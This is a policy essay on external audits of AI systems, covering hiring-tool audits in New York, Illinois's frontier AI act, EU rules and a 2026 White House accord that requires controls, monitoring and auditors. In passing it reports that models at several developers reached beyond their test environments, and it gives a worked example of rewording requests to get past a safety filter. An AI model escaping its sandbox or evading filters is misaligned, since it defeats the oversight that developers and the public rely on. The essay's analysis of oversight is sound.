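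The software industry objected even after that change. The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) called the scheme premature because California hadn't yet decided which uses of AI need an outside audit. The alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also pointed out that the bill didn't require verifiers to have a minimum level of experience or recognised accreditation, or to have their methods independently checked. It feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits in case somebody sued them.

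The criticism about competence is the most convincing. A state designation will impress customers whether or not the verifier is any good, so the agency should address competence when it writes the requirements. The complaint that the scheme is premature is weaker. Industry groups had earlier opposed AB 1405 partly because AI auditors lacked standards and rules of conduct, but somebody has to write those. TechNet, a trade group, argues more convincingly against creating these schemes state by state, since Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar ones with different assumptions.

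A federal system would avoid that problem. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill under which a federal centre would license verifiers, review their audit results and suspend or revoke the licences of bad verifiers. This system would be closer to the PCAOB than California's scheme, because the supervisor would see the audits themselves. California's verifiers have to send the state only an annual report on their methods, funding and governance.

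### How weak certification comes to light

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe with a valid certificate while filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never checked its business records or had the implants inspected. The certifier could have learned from purchase records that PIP was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold.

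Surgeons noticed the implants were rupturing unusually often. The French health regulator inspected the factory in 2010 and found the fraud, but by then hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. The Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to investigate if they saw signs of a problem. TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, had therefore seen mostly what PIP chose to show it. An AI auditor that reads only the documents a developer selects is in the same position.

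Many AI companies show their customers security certificates. In 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. These included SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant assesses a company's security controls. The original post, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), also alleged that the start-up wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. Delve denied the claims, saying that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates (IANS Research, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026).

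The allegations alone don't establish what happened, but a supervisor could investigate claims like these quite cheaply. It could collect 50 reports from one audit firm and search for identical findings about different companies. Some repeated wording is normal, but if the same test result or typing error appears in 30 reports, the supervisor should ask to see the evidence behind each one.

### Tests a supervisor could run

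A supervisor could have a second team repeat some audits without seeing the first team's findings, rather than wait for ruptured implants or a whistleblower to expose a bad audit. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults at a developer and the second finds ten, six of which are the same. The second team caught half of the faults the first had found, so it probably caught about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of around 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four undiscovered. The number of undiscovered faults is probably higher than this, because both teams will tend to miss the same difficult ones.

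Planted faults, such as false approvals in a copy of a developer's launch records, measure more directly what share of faults an auditor finds. If an auditor finds six of ten planted faults and 12 real ones, it has probably missed about eight real faults. This estimate is rough because an auditor that finds six of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the supervisor should combine results from several audits before it punishes anyone. It should also vary the planted faults, or auditors will learn to look for them and little else.

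The supervisor could also compare old audit reports with later incidents. After each serious incident, it would ask whether the weakness already existed at the time of the audit, whether it was within the auditor's scope, and whether the auditor reported it. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters would be a good case to examine. If an auditor had checked those filters during the gap and reported that they worked, it would have to explain how it reached that conclusion.

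Judging auditors by incident counts alone would be unfair. Suppose two auditors each pass 20 companies, and four of the first auditor's clients later have a serious incident but only one of the second's does. Even if the auditors were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time. The first auditor may also have taken on riskier clients. The supervisor would learn more from closely reading the earlier audit reports on those five companies than from comparing the counts.

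## Writing an audit requirement into law

Improving auditors has no effect on companies that never hire one. Legislators can make audits compulsory, but they then have to decide who must be audited, what the auditor measures, who does the audit and how often, who sees the report, and what happens if the result is bad.

Three laws have settled these questions differently. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that screens job applicants. The EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York State regulate the same developers but rely mainly on the companies' own reports.

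| Choice | New York City | Illinois | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers whose hiring tools weigh heavily in their decisions | Developers above set levels of computing and revenue | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Criteria | Selection rates by sex and race, with no pass mark | The act's rules, including the developer's own safety framework | The platform's duties under the Act |
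| Who chooses the auditor | The employer or the software's supplier | The developer | The platform |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly |
| Who sees the report | The public sees a summary | The state and the public see a redacted copy | Regulators see all of it; the public sees a redacted copy |
| After a bad result | Nothing, under this law | A possible fine, if the developer broke the act | The platform must respond within a month, and regulators can fine it for breaches |

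### Who needs an audit

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the city's test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion.

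Whether the law applies therefore depends on how the employer says it makes decisions. Suppose two companies use the same software to rank the same applicants. The company that treats the ranking as the most important factor needs an audit, but the one that says it gives equal weight to the ranking, the CV and a recruiter's opinion doesn't. An outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter actually gives a ranking. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, says in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that companies can properly consider themselves outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

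In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the law's effects a few months after enforcement began. They trained 155 students to act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The students looked for an audit report and the notice that tells applicants about the tool. After checking what the students found and emailing the employers, the researchers could confirm audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

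The 95% of employers with no report didn't necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool didn't count, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers sent only to people who applied. Still, 23 of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails said the law didn't apply to them.

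An employer also has a good reason to read the definition narrowly. The city can fine it up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for a single continuing violation, but a published report showing that a tool passes far fewer Black applicants could help those applicants win a much larger discrimination case. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that the fine is the smaller risk, especially if the city rarely looks for violations.

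The Digital Services Act avoids this problem because the European Commission designates the platforms the law covers and publishes the list, so anyone can see whose report is missing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses numerical thresholds instead. The version that passed the first chamber covers developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must file a statement with the state, which publishes a list of those that have filed.

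A numerical threshold is harder to dispute than a phrase like "substantially assist", but it can exempt a company that should be audited. A well-funded start-up could train a highly capable model before it earns $500 million, and so would not need an audit. For hiring tools, where a simple threshold is hard to find, the city could require every large employer to declare which screening software it uses and explain any claim to be exempt. Inspectors could then check some of the explanations.

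### What the auditor measures

The main figure in a New York audit is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 200 women, and passes 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the women's impact ratio is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70. If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex.

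American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, so 0.70 is a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says the law doesn't require any specific action, regardless of what the audit finds, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

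Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 published. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began their search.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low ratio puts an audit in the 53%.

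Gerchick and colleagues also show how easily missing data can change a result. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 70 ÷ 250, or 28%, and the ratio would fall to 0.56. If the tool passed them all, the rate would be 120 ÷ 250, or 48%, and the ratio would rise to 0.96. Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%. The second figure is more realistic, but neither supports an employer's claim that an audit has shown its tool to be fair.

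Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer's version passes 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, while another's passes 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each version has an impact ratio of 0.5. Combined, they pass 75 of 200 people in each group, and the ratio is 1.0. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing combined ratios from those for each position.

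If there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data, for which the city sets no requirements. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that used a random number generator to create applicants' scores, so its results described the generator rather than the tool. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect.

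Illinois requires auditors to judge much more than a ratio. Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and manages internal use of its models. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, and assesses its internal controls in detail. Letting developers write their own frameworks suits a field that changes quickly, but a developer with a weak framework can pass easily, as in any audit against a company's own policy.

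In China, the state writes the test itself. Providers of most public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. A technical standard from February 2024 requires assessors to draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and the model must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. This standard later became the basis of a national standard.

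A pass mark set before release gives officials a clear reason to stop a launch, and neither American law gives them one. But the Chinese assessment is mostly about what a chatbot tells the public, including whether its answers threaten state power or "core socialist values". Officials can learn little from it about how well the company protects its weights or controls models that only its staff use. It also doesn't require an outside auditor, since a provider can do the assessment itself and submit the results for official review. A country that copied the pass mark would still have to decide which harms to test for and limit its government's ability to use the test for censorship.

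### Who audits, and how often

New York City has no list of approved auditors. An auditor must not work for the employer or the tool's supplier, have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest but don't require the auditor to know anything about hiring software.

The Illinois bill requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the bill doesn't provide for anyone to repeat part of an audit, the way engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

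The act does give auditors access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, though the developer may require them to read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking. It also protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor among those they can report to. An employee who tells the auditor which records to ask for may therefore have no protection under the act.

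The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but doesn't require an outsider to do it. The requirement for outsiders comes from a code of practice, published in July 2025, that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, with two exceptions:

1. The new model is similar enough to one that has already been shown to be safe with regard to the risk in question.
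2. The developer looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are sensible when evaluators are scarce, but a developer could abuse them. It might call a model "similar" when the new version has much better tools, or offer evaluators so little time that none accepts. The Commission can demand information about either decision, and it should ask for the terms the evaluators turned down. Developers can also refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show another way that they comply with the Act.

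The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems. Some need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products against EU law. These are mainly AI systems in products that already need this approval, like many medical devices, and some biometric systems, like facial recognition, when the provider hasn't fully applied recognised standards. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider checks its own system. A company selling the same tool for screening job applicants in Paris and New York could therefore need an outside audit only in New York.

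In 2026 the EU postponed these checks, along with the other duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the standards that providers and notified bodies need, but people will use many of these systems for longer without the checks.

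A yearly audit is easy to enforce because everyone knows when it is due, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports that employers published in New York in 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool. A year is also a long time between audits of a frontier model. If a developer skips a required risk assessment before a release in March, an auditor who arrives in December may discover the omission after millions of people have used the model. Legislators could add a shorter check before each major release.

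### Who sees the report

New York employers publish their audit summaries on their own websites, and the city keeps no central collection. Wright and colleagues' students often clicked through more than a dozen pages without finding a summary. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching, and noticed that some employers or auditors replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. They recommend a public archive that keeps every version. It would cost the city very little and would stop employers from quietly removing results.

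The Illinois bill gives a developer 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy, and the bill allows redactions even when they ask to see the report. If a developer removes the most important finding as a trade secret, the officials who enforce the law may not know what it was and would struggle to tell whether the redaction was justified.

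The Digital Services Act handles this better. It lets platforms remove confidential information from the public version of the report, but they must give the full report to the Commission and their national regulator. An American state that doubts it can keep a developer's secrets safe could send a few officials to read the full text at the developer's offices, as the auditors may have to.

### What follows a bad result

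An audit duty also needs someone to enforce it. New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its system "ineffective". The comptroller's staff interviewed officials, made test calls to the city's complaints line and re-examined the enforcing agency's review of 32 companies, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

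Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the right agency, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The agency had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and publication. The staff called these "potential" because nobody had fully investigated them. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing, and those employers may have committed the most serious violations.

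The agency had relied mostly on complaints, which was never likely to work because rejected applicants seldom know that an employer used software to reject them, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that only two complaints arrived in the review period. The agency's commissioner at the time told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law. The city's technology office could have helped, but the comptroller found that the agency had largely failed to ask.

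The agency fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to direct complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the agency declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate all the potential violations.

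Its approach may be changing under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a research and analytics division, and that its early focus includes algorithmic decision-making. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees, and in May a council member proposed an AI oversight office inside the agency. These steps could expose more violations, but none changes the definition that lets employers decide whether they are covered.

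The Illinois bill has a different weakness, which is that its fines may be too low. A developer that skips its audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a thorough audit costs $5 million, paying a single fine would be cheaper. Bad publicity would probably deter a large developer from openly skipping its audit, but a fine tied to revenue would be a stronger deterrent. The bill also requires the auditor to recommend improvements where applicable, but it sets no deadline for the developer to make them.

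Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, but its audit requirement doesn't start until January 2028. The legislature therefore has a year to improve the requirement before anyone has to comply with it. Developers may be able to comply by following an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule also requires outside audits.

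Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. In the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors found that platforms met many of their individual duties, but many of the overall opinions were negative because one failed duty is enough to make them so. A platform with a small paperwork fault therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that ignores serious risks, which makes that opinion a poor way to compare platforms.

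The early audits were least useful on the most disputed questions. Some auditors declined to judge compliance with duties that the Commission was already investigating, and many relied on the platform's own interpretation of vague duties, such as reducing "systemic risks". In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had opened that investigation in 2023, before the first audits, so the case shows that a regulator with its own investigators can act without waiting for an auditor. The fine isn't evidence that the audits exposed the problem.

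### Do mandates produce box-ticking?

Critics of compulsory audits can find plenty of support in New York. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the groups the law names, leaving out age and disability. One auditor awarded passes even when the data lacked most applicants' sex or race, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. A supplier claimed its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening. An applicant who believes this claim is worse off than one who knows the tool is unchecked.

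A legal duty also covers companies that only want a document by the deadline and will look for the cheapest acceptable auditor. If legislators specify the method in detail, auditors may keep using it after it is out of date, but a vague requirement lets companies choose whichever method makes them look best.

Voluntary audits have weaknesses that better auditors can't fix. A developer can decline to invite anyone, limit the audit to a subject it is comfortable with, or end an awkward part of it, as Anthropic did with METR's check of its computing. American developers are also free to go back on the promises they made to the White House. Local Law 144, despite its faults, gave researchers more than a hundred audits, which they used to show what was wrong with the law. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois act as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes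 work, and companies that would fail that demonstration are unlikely to volunteer for it.

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that compulsory audits can be more than a formality. The plants had the same legal duty to be audited under the old and new rules, so the audits became more honest because the regulator changed how it ran them.

For frontier developers, a mandate seems worth the risk of some box-ticking. They are so few that a regulator could read every report in full and have specialists repeat some of the tests, which New York City could never do for all its employers. Illinois could start by giving its officials the unredacted reports and setting a deadline for fixing serious faults. New York City should first find out which employers use hiring tools, because stricter audits would achieve little while most employers can decide they don't need one.

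## The White House accord's requirement to hire outside auditors

Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028, but six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. No law requires them to do so, and they have promised very little about what the auditors will do.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI, part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign, and neither did any foreign developer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's wording on hacking to a series of incidents at Anthropic,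 Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments.

### Four layers of checking

The accord is about a page long, plus signatures. Under the wording in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must set up four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and must stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
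2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The third layer is broader than the testing the White House announced in 2023, when companies promised to have independent experts help test their systems before release. An auditor under the accord examines the company's controls, including those on models still in training, so it could find a problem that a test of the finished model would miss.

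But "operating as intended" is a weak standard if the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer designs a filter to block 70% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and it does. If each version of a request has an independent 70% chance of being blocked, an attacker who words the request four different ways has about a 76% chance of getting at least one version through. An auditor could still accurately report that the filter operates as intended, without saying that it is too weak.

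Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. A company that advertised an audit it never had might be sued for misleading customers or investors, but one that hired no auditor would probably suffer only embarrassment. The signers accepted that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

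### The dates agreed in December

The accord set no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, one of the two White House officials invited to help manage CAISSI, also attended. The White House published the agreed dates that evening.

| Deadline | Commitment | Does it include a public announcement? |
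|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | No |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | No |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | No |
| 31 January 2027 | As an aim, a compliance review by an independent committee of the board | No |

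The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. It does, because a missed date is easier to criticise than a vague promise. But a company can hire an auditor without naming it, so outsiders may not be able to tell on 1 January whether all six have complied.

Companies must also have an auditor in place a month before they must have minimum standards, so the auditor may start work with nothing definite to check the company against. A company might reasonably ask its new auditor to help write those standards, but the auditor would then be judging its own work. The board committee is meant to review compliance by the day the standards are due. An auditor hired on 31 December would have had only a month to work by then, so the committee's first review will probably rely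 on what the company's staff tell it.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the December statement describes the auditor's job as helping "to monitor model safety". That could mean monitoring the models continuously or just doing the assessment described in the accord, and a company that wants to do less can choose the second reading.

### What the accord leaves open

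| Question | What the companies have agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The auditor checks whether controls operate as intended | How strong the controls must be |
| Qualifications | The auditor is external and independent | What skills it needs, and what counts as independent |
| Access | Nothing specific | Which models, records and staff it can examine |
| Completion | Hiring by 31 December | When the work must finish, and how often to repeat it |
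| Who receives the report | The board committee | Whether officials, customers or the public see any of it |
| A bad finding | The committee makes sure the company fixes the problem | How soon, and whether the company must stop using the model meanwhile |

The accord also leaves each company to choose its auditor and doesn't rule out the usual auditee-pays model.

The most serious gap is probably that the accord names no one outside the company to receive the auditors' reports. A board committee can force changes that an outsider can't, and it may be more willing to read an embarrassing report if it stays private. But the accord is also supposed to give the public confidence, and the public can't get much from a report it never sees. A government that relies on these companies' claims would have the same problem, unless it negotiated access to the reports as a customer.

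### Criticism from the audit industry

Two people from audit firms have objected that the accord has no rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. For example, an auditor might have helped design the controls it reviews, or agreed to leave the main risks out of scope. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent checks on the quality of audits.

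In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argues that a credible audit market protects both the public and careful auditors, who might otherwise be undercut by careless ones.

Schellman and A-LIGN both sell audits to technology companies, so both would gain from rules that exclude cheaper competitors. Desai also praises a new product that combines a SOC 2 security report with AIUC-1 certification, without mentioning in that passage that Schellman is an approved AIUC-1 auditor. Their criticism is still correct, as anyone can confirm by reading the accord. Their self-interest matters more in judging the remedy, because requiring formal accreditation might exclude a non-profit such as METR, which knows more about testing frontier models than most accredited firms do. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and professional auditors bring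 different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

In June, before the accord, a contributor to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law read like a list of duties but was really a sequence, in which outside audits and other requirements depended on unstated prerequisites. The accord has the same weakness, because agreeing on what a competent audit involves is harder than hiring an auditor.

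### A start or a substitute?

Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, told reporters the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start, and said it wasn't the only thing the companies would ever do. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

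The administration prefers this approach over regulation. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised cooperation with AI companies as an alternative to regulating them. Trump told reporters that the companies should police themselves, and that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". It is hard, but METR and AISI have both done it. If the President doubts that outsiders can examine a model, his administration may not push the companies to give their auditors much access.

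Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects self-regulation. In a comment to NPR that Duball quotes, Pascal argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm. If Pascal means that voluntary audits can't help, that goes too far, since METR's unpaid reviews led Anthropic to revise a safety report. But those reviews happened because Anthropic wanted them, and Pascal's argument is much stronger for companies that don't want to be reviewed.

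### The case for starting voluntarily

The best argument for a voluntary start is speed. If the companies meet their deadline, they will have auditors about three months after signing, while Illinois will not require an audit until a year and a half after passing its law. Congress might take even longer. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" a House task force's earlier proposals on the technology, and that consensus had been "elusive".

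Johnson's remark also supports the argument that legislators should learn what works before they write detailed rules, because a statute is harder to change than a contract. Nobody has audited six frontier developers at once. The first attempts may show, for instance, that auditors need access to training records more than to finished models, or that most of the delay comes from agreeing on security.

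The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and they could use those meetings to share these lessons quickly. But they would then be writing the standards for their own audits, and legislators will learn nothing if only the six boards see the reports and methods. The companies could easily fix this by publishing each auditor's terms of engagement, including the access it had and the checks it couldn't do, even if they keep the findings private.

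Starting with voluntary audits could also delay a law, because a company can cite its auditor as evidence that it doesn't need regulation. Congress could avoid this by setting a deadline now, perhaps the end of 2027, to either require the audits by law or explain why the voluntary ones are good enough.

### Two audits that would both count

Suppose a developer requires its security team to approve any test that connects a model to the internet. Over a year, it runs 100 such tests and skips the approval for ten of them. In one case, a security engineer warns by email that the model might attack a real website, and a manager goes ahead anyway. Such a case is plausible. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face hack and that the company had ignored them.

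The developer could keep its promise with either of these audits:

| | Short review | Long audit |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Two auditors for two weeks | Six auditors for 17 weeks |
| Records | 40 documents that the company chooses | Any records the auditors ask for, including emails |
| Staff | One meeting with the head of safety | 30 private interviews |
| Tests | None | The auditors try to get past the filters and out of the test environment |
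| Likely finding | The company has a clear approval procedure | The company often ignored its procedure, once after a direct warning |

The short review would find the skipped approvals only if the company handed over the evidence. In the long audit, the team might read the records of 30 tests chosen at random, which would give it about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the ten. It could then ask the engineers about that test and find the email.

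The public could conclude from a favourable short review that the company has written down sensible controls and can describe them to a visitor, but not that staff follow them. Such a review would reach AAL-1 at best on the AI Assurance Levels. A favourable long audit would support the conclusion that the controls probably worked during the period examined, apart from any listed faults. It could approach AAL-2 if it covered the whole company, but it couldn't rule out a skilled deception.

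To see roughly how large the difference is, suppose that half of all developers have a serious hidden fault in their controls, and that neither audit ever fails a sound company. If the short review catches 5% of the faults, a developer that passes still has a 49% chance of having one, so the public learns almost nothing from the result. If the long audit catches 80%, the chance falls to 17%. These rates are guesses, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI audits.

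The long audit takes about 25 times as much labour as the short review. Unless customers can see what each auditor did, companies that buy either one get the same label, "independently audited". Sullivan's worry about undercutting is therefore reasonable, even though Sullivan has audits to sell.

### Who the auditors might be

The White House's statement of 3 December, as The Jerusalem Post reports it, names no auditors. Two of the companies already work with outsiders they might propose as auditors. Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal tools, and OpenAI is running pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

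These arrangements might satisfy the accord, which allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, but they fit the December wording less well. METR takes no money from AI companies, so they can't hire it in the ordinary sense. At Anthropic, it mainly studied how much AI was speeding up research, rather than whether the company's controls on hacking and biological threats work. A company that counts existing work towards its promise should say which of the accord's subjects that work covers, and hire someone else for the rest.

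The other companies have little time. Only a few specialist teams can test frontier models, and the companies confirmed the deadline just four weeks in advance. Some may hire a large consultancy that can sign a contract quickly and find the specialists later. That would meet the deadline, and it could work well if the consultancy brings in a good technical team, but nobody could judge the audit from the signed contract alone.

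### The first reports

Readers can start by checking whether a report discusses incidents they already know about. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed models that went beyond their test environments, which the controls in the accord's first layer should prevent. An auditor who examined those controls properly would explain why they failed and whether the repairs work. If a report from one of these companies doesn't mention the incidents, its scope was too narrow or it covers only the period after them.

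A good report will judge whether the controls are strong enough, as well as whether they operate as intended. It should include, or at least describe, the minimum standards the company adopted in January, and state whether the auditor helped write them. Legislators could use any large differences between the six companies' standards to see which company's were easiest to meet.

The publication date of an audit report will give some indication of how thorough the audit was. METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks and covered one main question. At that pace, an auditor hired on 31 December would finish in the second half of March 2027, so a report published in January is almost certainly a review of documents, unless the auditor started before the deadline. A later report isn't necessarily better, but a company that has published nothing by the summer should at least be able to name its auditor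 and say when the work will end.
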